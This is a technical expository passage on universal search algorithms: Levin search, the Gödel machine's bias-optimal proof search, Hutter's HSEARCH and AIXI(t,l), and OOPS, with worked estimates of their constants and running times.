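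Schmidhuber's original search was probabilistic, whereas Piepenbrock and Brugman went through the programs systematically. Their search of all programs of up to four numbers took 74 runs and 17,384 steps. It found two programs that fitted the three examples, and both gave the right answer for all other inputs. An unrestricted search would have taken more runs and steps, because Piepenbrock and Brugman left out obviously invalid programs and allowed only 10 cells of working storage, compared with 1,000 in the original. In the other experiment, where the network had to add up the positions of the inputs that are 1, they again found the same solution as Schmidhuber.

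The search succeeded because the tasks have very short solutions. If each number in a program could take 13 equally likely values, a program of four numbers would have a probability of 1 in 28,561. With a running time of 201 steps, the bound 4t/P is about 23 million steps, a fraction of a second on a current computer. For a solution of 20 numbers with the same running time, it is 1.5 × 10²⁵ steps, or about 480 million years at a billion steps a second. Programs were also checked only on the three training examples, so whether a program worked on other inputs depended on whether the bias towards short programs suited the task. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber later replaced the instruction language with one that describes weights by frequency coefficients, which they call more natural and often more practical. This changes which networks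 have short descriptions, and so changes the bias.

### When a test takes a lifetime

Checking a set of weights against three examples takes almost no time, but it is much harder to check whether a behaviour is good for an agent that wants to maximise its lifetime reward. To measure the total reward, the agent would have to follow that behaviour for the rest of its life. Schmidhuber concludes that it could test only one program, because "afterwards life would be over". In the definition of n-bias-optimality, t(p, r) would then equal the agent's lifetime T. The condition t(p, r) ≤ P(p | r) × T / n could hold only if P and n were both 1, meaning that the agent already knew which program to choose.

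Shorter trials can be misleading. In an example from Schmidhuber's paper on OOPS, an agent may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n. The left box is better for the first nine trials, so a search based on those trials would choose it. In the tenth trial, the right box contains 1,024 francs and the left only 1,000, and by the twentieth the right box contains over 500 times as much. To switch in time, the agent has to predict the rewards from the pattern so far.

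The phase version also has to restart programs from the same initial state. This is possible with a simulated robot arm, but a real arm may not return to exactly the same position, and a robot destroyed in one trial cannot try again. Proofs avoid both difficulties because they are quick to check and the machine can delete a failed attempt and start again. The Gödel machine can therefore apply Levin search to proof techniques, even though it could not apply the search directly to behaviours.

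## Bias-optimal proof search in the Gödel machine

A proof can show what a behaviour would earn before the agent tries it. In the two-box example, suppose the agent's axioms include the rule for what the boxes contain. The agent can then prove by simple arithmetic, before opening either box, that the right box is better from the tenth trial onwards. Schmidhuber wants the Gödel machine to replace slow tests with quick proofs wherever the outcome of a test is predictable.

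This can save a lot of time. An agent with 10¹⁵ steps left would need all of them to test one behaviour fully. A proof of a million lines, at a thousand steps per line, takes 10⁹ steps, a millionth as many. The time t(p, r) for creating and testing a candidate, in the definition of n-bias-optimality, falls by the same factor. A 4-bias-optimal search that used all the agent's remaining steps would be certain to find this proof if the program that writes it had a probability of at least four in a million.

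The method works only where the axioms are informative enough. Without a rule for the boxes, the agent can prove nothing about the tenth trial and has to rely on its solver.

### Proofs and the programs that write them

Listing proofs by length takes exponential time, whereas BIOPS tries short proof techniques early even if their proofs are long. Take again the step-by-step proof that bit 7 of storage is still 0 at step 1,000,000. Suppose that a listing skips all invalid proofs, and that only two valid continuations remain at each line. There are then 2^1,000,000 proofs of a million lines, a number with about 301,000 digits. A proof technique can write the same proof with a loop:

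1. Append the axiom that bit 7 is 0 at step 1, and set t to 1.
2. Append the axiom that if bit 7 is 0 at step t, it is 0 at step t + 1.
3. Apply modus ponens to these two lines, which yields "bit 7 is 0 at step t + 1".
4. Delete the two lines just used, add 1 to t, and return to line 2 of this list unless t has reached 1,000,000.

If this loop is 20 instructions long in a language with 64 distinct instructions, there are 64²⁰ programs of the same length. That is a 37-digit number, but it is still far smaller than the number of proofs.

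The advantage depends on the proof being long and repetitive. If the inference rules include mathematical induction, the fact about bit 7 also has a proof of a few lines, and a listing might reach that one sooner. Techniques help most when no such shortcut exists, for example when a proof has to follow the execution of a program step by step. They help least with irregular proofs, where they must specify each line separately.

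### The six instructions

A proof technique can do arithmetic, run loops and write to its own scratch area like any other program. It can also read any part of the machine's storage, including the proof searcher's code. But only six special instructions can change the proof, the candidate rewrite (switchprog) or the switchbit.

| Instruction | Effect | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | Appends the nth axiom to the proof | The nth axiom must exist |
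| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies the kth inference rule to lines m and n and appends the result | If the rule does not fit, the technique's run ends |
| delete-theorem(m) | Deletes line m to free storage | Later inferences cannot use the line |
| set-switchprog(m, n) | Copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog | The bits must lie within the scratch area |
| state2theorem(m, n) | Reads bits m to n of storage and appends a theorem about their contents at a stated time | Has no effect if the bits might change during the reading |
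| check() | Tests whether the last line is a target theorem and, if so, starts the switch | Exits if too little time remains before t₁ |

These restrictions make it impossible to construct an invalid proof. The proof is empty when a technique starts, and only three instructions can add a line: get-axiom adds an axiom, apply-rule adds a line that follows from two earlier ones, and state2theorem adds an observation. Trying to apply modus ponens to the lines "A" and "if B then C", for example, ends the run. Each new line is therefore valid if the earlier ones are. A technique made of random instructions may waste time, but it can't produce a false proof of a target theorem from true axioms.

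Checking also takes less computation than in Hutter's calculation. A call to apply-rule contains the numbers of the lines that justify the new one, so the machine doesn't have to search for them and only compares the formulas. When the technique reaches the target theorem, the machine has already checked every line of the proof.

Deleting lines lets long proofs fit in limited storage. The loop for bit 7 derives a million lines but never needs more than a few at once. The remaining lines are valid but no longer form a complete proof, so checking the proof afterwards requires running the technique again, with the same inputs if it read any.

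The instruction state2theorem needs special care because it turns an observation into a theorem, and some parts of storage change while it is reading them. One example is the instruction pointer, which records the instruction the processor is executing. Reading it takes several instructions, so its value would be out of date before the reading was complete. Schmidhuber therefore has state2theorem first check whether the requested bits could change during the reading. A technique may still be able to work out the pointer's value from the code and the hardware axioms. The designer can also have the hardware copy such fast-changing values to a reserved area at regular intervals.

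The argument assumes that the hardware carries out all six instructions correctly. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version of the machine in which theorems hold only with a certain probability.

### BIOPS step by step

BIOPS needs a bias over proof techniques. Schmidhuber's example is

P(w) = K^(−l(w))

where K is the number of instructions in the programming language and l(w) is the number of instructions in the technique w. With K = 64, a technique of one instruction has probability 1/64, and one of two instructions has probability 1/4,096. Each further instruction makes a technique 64 times less probable. The techniques are self-delimiting, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

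The search (Method 5.1 in the 2009 paper) uses the phases of Levin search. In phase i = 1, 2, 3, …, BIOPS does the following:

1. Take each technique w with a probability of at least 2^(−i).
2. Run w until it halts, makes an error or has used 2^i × P(w) steps.
3. Undo the changes that w made to storage, and go on to the next technique.

Since 64 is 2⁶, techniques of one instruction first run in phase 6, techniques of two instructions in phase 12, and so on.

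To undo changes quickly, BIOPS keeps a mark for every storage cell that techniques can write to. The first time a technique changes a cell, BIOPS sets the mark and saves the cell's old value on a list. After the run, it restores the values on the list and clears the marks. Even if a technique changes a cell a thousand times, BIOPS has only one value to restore for that cell. Undoing therefore takes hardly more time than the run itself, whereas resetting all storage after a run of ten steps could take millions of steps.

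Many techniques begin with the same instructions, and BIOPS reruns them for each technique. A more complicated procedure can run a shared beginning once and then try its continuations. Schmidhuber recommends this only for techniques that do not read changing parts of storage, because a result saved from an earlier run might otherwise be out of date.

BIOPS relies on proof techniques to call check(), whereas ordinary Levin search checks every program's output itself. The phases continue until a technique calls check() and the check succeeds, or until the machine's life ends. If a technique derives a target theorem but halts without calling check(), BIOPS deletes the proof along with everything else the technique wrote.

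BIOPS is near-bias-optimal but not necessarily the best searcher for the machine's utility. It can therefore find a proof that a different proof searcher would yield higher utility, in which case the machine replaces BIOPS. Schmidhuber regards BIOPS as only one possible starting point.

### When the same technique gives different proofs

Levin search normally runs programs that give the same result every time. But a proof technique may read the clock or the machine's inputs, which change during the search, so its result can depend on when it starts.

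For instance, a technique for the robot with the fuel tank might read the fuel gauge and use the reading to prove that the robot should leave the depot. The proof works if the tank is full but fails if BIOPS runs the technique while the tank is half empty. BIOPS will run the technique again in the next phase, but each phase can take twice as long as the one before, and the tank may be half empty then too.

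Schmidhuber replies that some techniques can adapt to when they run. A technique can read the clock and calculate a suitable t₁ and switchprog from it, or it can wait for a useful input to reappear. Both make the search longer. If reading the clock and calculating t₁ takes three extra instructions, the technique becomes 64³, or about 262,000, times less probable. Waiting uses up the time allotted to the technique. If a technique with a probability of one in a billion waits for a million steps, the wait can add 4 × 10¹⁵ steps to the bound on the search, or about 46 days at a billion steps a second.

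New inputs can also shorten the search. The designer may include an axiom that lets the machine accept certain marked inputs as theorems without proof. A teacher can then supply a difficult intermediate result, which a short technique can copy into the proof. BIOPS tries this technique early because short techniques have high probabilities. Schmidhuber warns that such help may be dangerous. If the teacher makes a mistake, the machine can derive a harmful rewrite without breaking any of its rules. Experimental results can also help by ruling out many possible futures of the environment, which reduces the number of techniques worth considering.

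BIOPS will still miss nearly all the theorems that observation could provide. A stretch of 1,000 bits contains 500,500 sections that state2theorem could read, and at every step there is a true statement about the content of each. In Schmidhuber's illustration, one reading takes 5,555 steps, during which almost 2.8 billion such statements become available and the machine records one. No search method can avoid this, because reading takes time on any computer.

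### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves (Theorem 5.1 in the 2009 paper) that if some unknown technique w needs at most f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k, no matter when it starts, then BIOPS needs at most O(f(k)) steps. The difficulty k is a whole number that depends on the task.

This follows because BIOPS gives w a share of the time proportional to P(w), and so needs O(f(k)/P(w)) steps. Since 1/P(w) is a constant that doesn't depend on k, the bound is O(f(k)). Requiring w to work at any starting time rules out techniques such as the one that needs a full tank.

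The theorem applies to a family of proof tasks that a single technique can solve. For example, suppose the task is to prove that bit 7 stays at 0 for k steps. A 20-instruction loop might write the proof in 50 × k steps. By the bound 4t/P for Levin search, BIOPS then needs at most 4 × 50 × k × 64²⁰, or about 2.7 × 10³⁸ × k steps. This bound grows in proportion to k, while the number of proofs in a listing with two continuations per line grows as 2^k.

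BIOPS is therefore much faster for large k. But if the listing takes only one step per proof, it takes longer than the bound for BIOPS only once k reaches about 135. Both figures are then above 10⁴⁰ steps, or more than 10²³ years at a billion steps a second, so neither guarantees a proof in a realistic time.

Before its first rewrite, a Gödel machine is searching for a single target theorem, not a family of theorems. For a fixed k, f(k) is just a number, and O() notation allows any constant factor. If w needs a million steps, a search of 10²¹ steps and a search of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps both satisfy Theorem 5.1, as does listing proofs by length, provided it eventually reaches a suitable proof. For the first rewrite, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing except that the search will end if the machine runs long enough. This is an inference from the form of the theorem, but Schmidhuber's comments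 support it. He adds the condition that the machine's lifetime must be long enough to absorb the constant factor, and he describes the initial search as "merely O()-optimal".

In his paper on OOPS, Schmidhuber is more critical of such constants. He points out that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, but will take no comfort from it. He writes that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe. With 64 equally likely instructions, 1/P(w) exceeds this limit for any technique of 84 or more instructions, so by his standard the theorem has no practical meaning for programs longer than about a page.

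The expression f(k)/P(w) in the proof of the theorem is more useful than the theorem itself. With the factor 4 from Levin search, it gives a definite number of steps for a single target theorem. Calculating that number requires knowing the length and running time of a technique that works. The designer doesn't know either in advance, but can calculate how long the search would take for various lengths.

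### Eight instructions and twenty

In a language of K = 64 instructions, a technique of l instructions first gets a budget of 2²⁰ steps in phase 6l + 20. That is 1,048,576 steps, just enough for a technique that needs a million steps to write its proof and call check(). If the technique has eight instructions, it gets this budget in phase 68. Running the techniques in all phases up to and including this one takes at most 2⁶⁹ steps, and undoing their changes can roughly double the total, bringing it close to 4t/P. The earlier derivation of this bound did not count the undoing, but it allowed for a final budget almost twice as large as necessary, while here the final budget is only slightly larger than the technique needs.

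| Length of the technique | Bound on search steps | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second | Time at 10⁹ steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 instructions | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 0.07 milliseconds | 19 hours |
| 6 instructions | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 seconds | 9 years |
| 8 instructions | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 19 minutes | 36,000 years |
| 10 instructions | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 53 days | 150 million years |
| 12 instructions | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 600 years | 600 billion years |
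| 20 instructions | 5.3 × 10⁴² | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years | 1.7 × 10²⁶ years |

If an eight-instruction technique can write the proof, a machine running 10¹⁸ steps a second finds it within about 20 minutes. If the shortest suitable technique has 20 instructions, the upper bound on the search time is more than ten million times the age of the universe. With a computer a thousand times faster, the technique could be less than two instructions longer for the same search time. The technique's own running time matters much less than its length. If it needed a billion steps instead of a million, the search would take a thousand times as long, but two more instructions would lengthen the search by even more.

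A language of 64 instructions is a realistic assumption. In Schmidhuber's experiments with OOPS, the initial language had 68 instructions before he added task-specific ones. With K = 68, the bound for 20 instructions would be 3.4 times higher. A smaller language would make each instruction more probable, but programs would need more of them. In a language of two instructions, for example, a program six times as long would have the same probability.

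A proof technique with twenty instructions and no loops can produce only a short proof. If each argument takes one instruction to supply, appending an axiom takes at least two instructions and applying a rule takes four. Setting switchprog and calling check() take another four, which leaves 16. These are enough for a six-line proof with four axioms and two inferences, not counting the instructions that produce the rewrite itself. A longer proof would need a loop, a result supplied by a teacher or more powerful instructions.

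The bound also depends on the assumption that all 64 instructions are equally likely at every point. Suppose instead that the earlier instructions always narrow the next one to eight equally likely choices, including the right one. A technique of 20 instructions then has probability 8^(−20), the same as a technique of 10 instructions in the table, and the bound falls from 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years to 53 days. If the bias gives the right instruction a probability of zero at any point, BIOPS will never find that technique.

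## Hutter's fastest algorithm for well-defined problems

In Levin search and BIOPS, the right candidate runs slowly because it never gets more than a tiny share of the processor's time. HSEARCH uses small shares only while it looks for a good program, and then gives the program it finds 80% of the processor's time. It has to commit to a program before there is an answer to check, so it requires a proof that the program is correct and a proved limit on its running time.

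HSEARCH therefore also works on problems whose answers are slow to check. The problem only needs a formal specification p*, which may be a slow program that solves it or a mathematical description of the function to compute. Hutter's theorem applies to every program p that provably gives the same output as p* for all inputs and whose running time on input x is provably at most t_p(x). For each such program, HSEARCH solves the problem within

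5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p, x) + c_p

steps, where time(t_p, x) is the number of steps needed to calculate the bound t_p(x). The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody has to know the program, its time bound or the proof beforehand.

### Three processes on one processor

HSEARCH runs three processes in parallel.

| Process | Share of time | Task | Part of the bound it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
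| A | 10% | Goes through all proofs in order of length | c_p |
| B | 10% | Calculates the time bounds of the programs that A has found | d_p · time(t_p, x) |
| C | 80% | Runs the program with the lowest time bound so far | 5 · t_p(x) |

Process A looks at the last line of each valid proof. If this line states that some program p gives the same output as p* for every input and never takes longer than the bound t, A adds the pair (p, t) to a list. The same program can appear several times with different bounds.

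Process B calculates these bounds for the actual input x. Each bound is the output of a program, and some of these programs are slow. One way to bound the running time of p is to run p and count the steps, which takes as long as solving the problem. B therefore applies Levin search to the list, giving each pair a fraction 2^(−l(p)−l(t)) of its time, where l(p) and l(t) are the lengths of p and t in bits. Whenever B obtains a bound lower than the best so far, the corresponding program p becomes C's next choice.

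Process C runs its currently chosen program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, restarting each time. It switches to a better program only between runs. If p* is a program, C starts with it. HSEARCH stops when a run produces an answer.

Suppose that after a million steps in total, B finds that a certain program needs at most 10 million steps for this input, and that the program will use all 10 million. By then C has taken 800,000 steps and is in the middle of a run of 524,288 steps on an older program. It completes that run and then tries the new program with limits of about 1, 2, 4 and 8 million steps, which are all too short. The next limit is about 16.8 million, so the program finishes on that run. C has then taken 26.8 million steps, and the whole algorithm about 33.5 million.

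### Where the factor 5 comes from

C's limits double, so the first sufficient limit is at most twice t_p(x). All runs through that one add up to less than twice that limit, or at most 4 · t_p(x) steps. Since C gets 80% of the time, the total is at most 4 / 0.8 = 5 times t_p(x) steps. Hutter's derivation counts the last run in full, but the program may halt partway through it, which is why the example stays well below 50 million.

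The other terms cover the time before C learns about the program. A has to check up to 2^(l+1) proofs, where l is the length in bits of the proof it needs, and each check takes on the order of l² steps. With a tenth of the processor's time, A needs ten times as many steps on the clock. B then needs another 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time(t_p, x) steps to calculate the bound. At that moment C may be busy with another program, and if the right program or a different one succeeds in this run or the next, the total is at most four times the time that has passed. Multiplying 10 by 4 gives Hutter's constants:

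d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(l+1) · O(l²)

The analysis assumes a machine that can switch between programs without losing time. Hutter also describes a sequential version that runs all operations for a limited time and then restarts them with twice the limit. This slows A and B by at most a factor of 4 and doesn't slow C.

The theorem has no large factor in front of t_p(x), unlike Levin's bound of 2^(l(p)) · t. In HSEARCH, the exponential search time ends when A and B have found the program, and A's part of that time doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The search therefore adds only a constant to the running time, provided that the time bound is quick to calculate.

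If the time bound is slow to calculate, much of the multiplicative constant returns. For some programs, including programs for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), there may be a proof of correctness but no good bound that is quick to calculate. The bound can then be the running time itself, found by counting the program's steps. This makes time(t_p, x), the time needed to calculate the bound, about as large as the running time, and the factor grows from 5 to 5 + d_p. If p and t_p together have 200 bits, d_p is 6 × 10⁶¹. The theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, but Hutter considers its conditions realistic for tasks such as combinatorial puzzles or computing the digits of π, where people usually prove that their algorithms are correct and often prove good time bounds as well.

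### How large the additive constant is

The following table gives c_p for several proof lengths, taking the constant in O(l²) as 1.

| Length of the proof | c_p in steps | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 minutes |
| 60 bits | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4 days |
| 70 bits | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 15 years |
| 100 bits | 1.0 × 10³⁶ | 32 billion years |
| 1,000 bits | 8.6 × 10³⁰⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸³ years |

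A proof of 1,000 bits is very short, about 125 letters of text. The last line of any such proof must contain the whole code of the program and of its time bound, so the proof is always longer than the program. The exponent in c_p is therefore larger than the one in Levin's factor, and HSEARCH has the better guarantee only for very long computations. For a 100-bit program with a 1,000-bit proof, Levin search needs at most 1.3 × 10³⁰ times the program's running time, not counting the time to check the answer. The bound for HSEARCH is lower only if the program runs for more than about 7 × 10²⁷⁸ steps.

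HSEARCH can spread the constant over many inputs. The proofs that A searches for don't depend on x, so A can continue where it stopped when a new input arrives. Hutter points out that only the first input incurs the full c_p. But averaged over a billion inputs, 8.6 × 10³⁰⁸ steps is still about 10³⁰⁰ steps per input.

Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could reduce the constants, perhaps for restricted classes of problems. He also mentions an idea he calls more speculative, holographic proofs, which in some circumstances can be checked exponentially faster. He writes that they would reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. Faster checking alone would shrink the factor l² in c_p, but A would still have to check up to 2^(l+1) proofs.

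### Multiplying matrices

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations, just under 2n³. Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that takes c · n^2.81 operations for some constant c. If the specification p* is the standard method, HSEARCH still needs at most 5c · n^2.81 steps plus lower-order terms, because a proof exists that Strassen's method gives the same results. The time bound is a simple formula in n, so the number of steps B needs to calculate it grows only with the square of log n.

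The guarantee also covers methods that nobody has found. If some program multiplies matrices in d · n² log n steps and a suitable proof exists for it, HSEARCH takes at most five times as many steps as that program, apart from the additive terms. Levin search has no similar guarantee, because it would have to check each candidate product, and Hutter knew of no way to do this in fewer than about n^2.81 steps.

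In practice HSEARCH would not even reach Strassen's method. At a billion steps a second, process A can check all proofs of up to about 32 bits in a day. That is the length of four letters, too short for any proof about two multiplication programs. C would therefore keep running the standard method with its doubling limits, and HSEARCH would take up to five times as long as the standard method alone. The standard method would need as many steps as c_p for a 1,000-bit proof only if n were about 10¹⁰³. Each matrix would then have over 10²⁰⁵ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

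Hutter chose this example partly because of the constant c in Strassen's algorithm, which he wrote in 2002 was so large that the standard method was faster for all matrices of practical size. He admitted that the bounds on his own constants were "tremendous", and suggested that readers could take his paper as another warning about O() notation. At the end, he asked whether searching for asymptotically fastest programs will typically lead to programs that are slow at practical sizes. His three examples (Levin search, matrix multiplication and HSEARCH) suggest that it will, though he allowed that this might be due to "our inability to do better".

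### Five, 4 + ε or 1 + ε

Hutter presented the algorithm in 2001 in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, with a factor of 5 in front of t_p(x). The 2002 version adds that the factor can fall to 4 + ε, for any positive ε, if C gets a larger share. For example, giving C 98% and A and B 1% each makes the factor 4 / 0.98, or about 4.08, but makes c_p and d_p ten times larger. Hutter wrote that he could not reduce the factor any further.

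Schmidhuber's paper on the Gödel machine nevertheless gives the factor as 1 + ε and cites Hutter's 2002 paper, which doesn't contain this figure. In his paper on OOPS, Schmidhuber attributes the figure to a personal communication from Hutter in 2002. Neither of Schmidhuber's papers explains how to achieve it.

A small change to process C would be enough, though Hutter may have had another method in mind. Suppose C continues its current program without restarting it, and switches to a new one only if the new program's time bound is lower than the number of steps the current one may still need. Once B has calculated t_p(x), C needs at most t_p(x) more steps, whichever program it is running. If C gets 80% of the steps, this takes 1.25 · t_p(x) steps in total, and with 99% it takes about 1.01 · t_p(x). In the earlier example, HSEARCH would finish after 13.5 million steps instead of 33.5 million.

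The factor 1 + ε is therefore plausible, but by Hutter's own analysis his published schedule achieves 4 + ε at best. The difference hardly matters in practice, because c_p is much larger than any saving, and a smaller ε makes c_p even larger.

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, tries to remove the additive constant instead. His algorithm applies Levin search to proofs. It works in phases, each with a limit of t steps, and t doubles from one phase to the next. In each phase, it goes through the proofs of up to log₂ t bits, calculates the time bounds of any programs they establish, and runs the program with the lowest bound for at most t steps. Chedid concludes that the search takes at most O(l²) · t_p(x) steps, where l is again the length of the proof, with no additive constant.

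This conclusion depends on the often false assumption that the search stops in a phase with t no larger than t_p(x). The algorithm doesn't reach a proof of l bits until t is at least 2^l. If the proof has 100 bits and the program needs 1,000 steps, the claimed bound is about 10 million steps, but the algorithm can't consider that proof before a phase with a limit of 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. The formula leaves out the time needed to find the proof, which is still exponential in the proof's length.

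### Blum's speed-up theorem

HSEARCH seems to conflict with Manuel Blum's 1967 theorem that some functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another computes it much faster on all but finitely many inputs. The speedup can be as large as from 2^t steps to t steps. There is then a still faster program, and so on without end. The programs in this sequence get longer and longer, and no algorithm can generate the sequence.

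Hutter's theorem doesn't conflict with Blum's because it covers only programs with a proof of correctness. HSEARCH is a program for Blum's function, so there must be a program q that takes only t steps on inputs where HSEARCH takes 2^t. If the axioms could prove that q is correct, HSEARCH would need at most (5 + d_q) · t + c_q steps, even if q's own running time were the only available time bound. For large t this is far less than 2^t, which is a contradiction. The axioms therefore can't prove that q is correct, and A never adds q to its list.

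Hutter's theorem would be false without the restriction to provable programs. The restriction excludes little that a programmer would want to use, since someone who can't show that a program is correct has little reason to trust its output. But it means "fastest" in the title of Hutter's paper refers only to programs with proofs in a particular set of axioms.

The word "shortest" in the title refers to program length, where Hutter's result differs from Blum's. In Blum's sequence, a faster program must eventually be longer. HSEARCH can use the shortest program provably equivalent to p* as its specification. It adds only a fixed number of instructions, so the combined program is close to the shortest possible. The combined program also satisfies the bound of 5 · t_p(x) plus the additive terms for every provable program p. A longer provable program can avoid the additive terms and reduce the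 factor 5, but it can't have a better order of growth.

Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that HSEARCH is not itself provably equivalent to p*. HSEARCH gives correct answers only if its axioms never prove a false equivalence, so a proof from those axioms that HSEARCH is correct would also prove that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Hutter's argument for HSEARCH is sound, but it can't be carried out within the proof system that HSEARCH uses. A search restricted to programs provably equivalent to p* would therefore never find HSEARCH.

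### AIXI(t,l), an agent on the same plan

HSEARCH computes an answer for a given input. Hutter had already used a similar method in 2000 for an agent that tries to collect reward in an unknown environment. This agent, *AIXI(t,l)*, is a limited version of *AIXI*, his theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers a class of possible environments, typically all computable ones, weights them by probability and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This generally requires unlimited computing resources for each action, so AIXI(t,l) considers only programs that have at most l bits and take at most t steps per action.

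Each of these programs proposes an action and estimates its own future reward. Choosing the highest estimate from all of them would favor programs that overestimate, so before its first action, AIXI(t,l) goes through all proofs of at most L bits and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their future reward, whatever has happened so far. In each later cycle, it runs all the programs it has kept (at most about 2^l) and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

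Schmidhuber gives the set-up time as O(L · 2^L) and the time per cycle as O(t · 2^l). For L = 100, again with a constant of 1, the set-up takes 1.3 × 10³² steps, or 4 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. If l = 40 and t = 1,000, each action then takes about a millisecond. With l = 100, which would require longer proofs and so a longer set-up, each action takes 40 million years. When L is much larger than l, almost all of the work is in the set-up, which an asymptotic analysis leaves out because it happens only once and doesn't depend on the problem.

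HSEARCH at least runs the specification p* while it searches for something better. AIXI(t,l) does nothing in its environment until the set-up is over.

### Comparison with the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber notes that HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) are the closest relatives of the Gödel machine. All three search for proofs about programs and then run programs chosen on the basis of those proofs. In Hutter's two algorithms, the designer fixes the proof search permanently. HSEARCH's process A keeps going through proofs in order of length even if it finds a far better way to search. A Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, so Schmidhuber argues that it could shrink constants that Hutter's algorithms can't. Hutter's optimality bound follows from the fixed shares of 10%, 10% and 80%, whereas the Gödel machine's global optimality theorem requires that the machine can read and change all of its software.

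HSEARCH and the Gödel machine also differ in what they have to prove. Suppose the task is to factorise the single number 8,051. HSEARCH looks for a program that provably factorises every whole number within a known time, which Schmidhuber calls proving more than is necessary. A Gödel machine only has to prove that a rewrite raises its utility, and for this task it would be enough for the new code to factorise 8,051 sooner.

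The Gödel machine's proofs are not necessarily shorter, because a general statement can have a short proof where a particular case requires a long calculation. The target theorem also has to account for the machine's own later proof search, whereas process A never has to prove anything about HSEARCH itself. A narrower goal helps most when the task occurs once and the environment is simple. If the same problem comes up with many different inputs, the general proof that HSEARCH looks for is more useful.

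Schmidhuber also objects that HSEARCH ignores the cost of proof search. Hutter's theorem states this cost as c_p, and his paper estimates it, so only the O() notation hides it. But the algorithm itself does ignore the cost, because A and B together take a fifth of the processor's time even when there is no prospect of finding a better program before C finishes. In a Gödel machine, future search time counts towards utility, and the machine can change how it divides its time. Until it has proved such a change useful, though, its searcher's share is as fixed as that of A and B.

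HSEARCH has a clearer guarantee than the Gödel machine. For a sufficiently long computation, it is at most five times slower than any program with a suitable proof, and Hutter gives a formula for how long is sufficient. The Gödel machine's global optimality theorem compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would find later. But HSEARCH can't maximise expected reward, so it can't replace a Gödel machine that controls a robot.

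A designer can also combine them by using HSEARCH or AIXI(t,l) as the Gödel machine's initial solver. Schmidhuber's example is again an environment where repeating one action, pressing a lever, brings the most reward. With AIXI(t,l) as the solver, the machine would start on the long set-up and receive no reward. If the axioms describe the lever, a short proof may show that interrupting the set-up to start pressing is better, and the machine could make that rewrite as soon as its searcher found the proof. The example favours the Gödel machine because the designer has supplied axioms from which the best behaviour follows almost at once.

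## Reusing earlier solutions: the optimal ordered problem solver

Levin search does not reuse solutions to earlier tasks. If it spends an hour finding a program that squares a number, and the next task is to compute a fourth power, it starts again with the shortest programs and has to find squaring a second time. Asymptotic analysis does not capture this repeated work, because experience with earlier tasks changes only the constant factor. Schmidhuber designed the optimal ordered problem solver (OOPS) to reduce that factor when tasks come in a sequence.

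In the 1990s he and two colleagues had tried a simpler method, Adaptive Levin Search. Whenever a program solved a task, the method raised that program's probability by an amount that depended on a fixed learning rate, and lowered the probabilities of the alternatives. A change that suited the first task could slow down the search on the second. The rule for changing the probabilities also stayed the same, however much experience the system gathered.

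### Frozen programs

OOPS works through the tasks in order. For task n, it starts with a small time limit T and does the following:

1. Spend up to T/2 steps on the most recent successful program and its extensions, testing them only on task n.
2. Spend up to T/2 steps on fresh programs with any beginning, testing them on all tasks from 1 to n.
3. If no program has succeeded, double T and return to line 1 of this list.
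4. Otherwise, freeze the successful program, so that no later program can overwrite it, and go on to task n + 1.

OOPS doesn't need to test extensions on the earlier tasks because the programs are self-delimiting. A program receives a new instruction only when its execution runs past its current end. The old program solves tasks 1 to n − 1 without doing so, which means the extended program never reaches the added instructions on those tasks. A fresh program hasn't been shown to solve the earlier tasks, so OOPS must test it on all n. If the user only wants a solution to the latest task, such as a shorter route than the best so far, OOPS can skip the earlier tasks in line 2 as well.

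Fresh programs can also call a frozen program as a subroutine, or copy it into writable storage, edit the copy and run the result. Suppose a language has 64 equally likely instructions, and a new task needs a program of ten instructions, eight of which repeat a frozen program. If calling the frozen program takes two instructions, the new program needs four in total, which makes it 64⁶, or about 69 billion, times more probable than the ten-instruction version.

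Unlike Adaptive Levin Search, OOPS achieves this gain without lowering other probabilities. When only two programs have been frozen, a program that tries to call the third ends in an error. Once a third is frozen, the same program works, and all other programs keep their probabilities. But as the collection of frozen programs grows, a program needs more instructions to pick out the right piece of code, and Schmidhuber expects that many later frozen programs will mainly contain methods for finding and editing earlier ones.

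### Growing a program one instruction at a time

OOPS runs each program while still building it. When it reaches the end of the instructions chosen so far, it tries each possible next instruction, continuing each attempt until the program needs another instruction, causes an error or runs out of time. The time limit is T/2 multiplied by the probability of the instructions chosen so far. After each attempt, OOPS restores the storage to its state before that instruction, using marks and saved values as BIOPS does. If two programs share their first nine instructions, OOPS therefore needs to run those nine only once within a given time limit.

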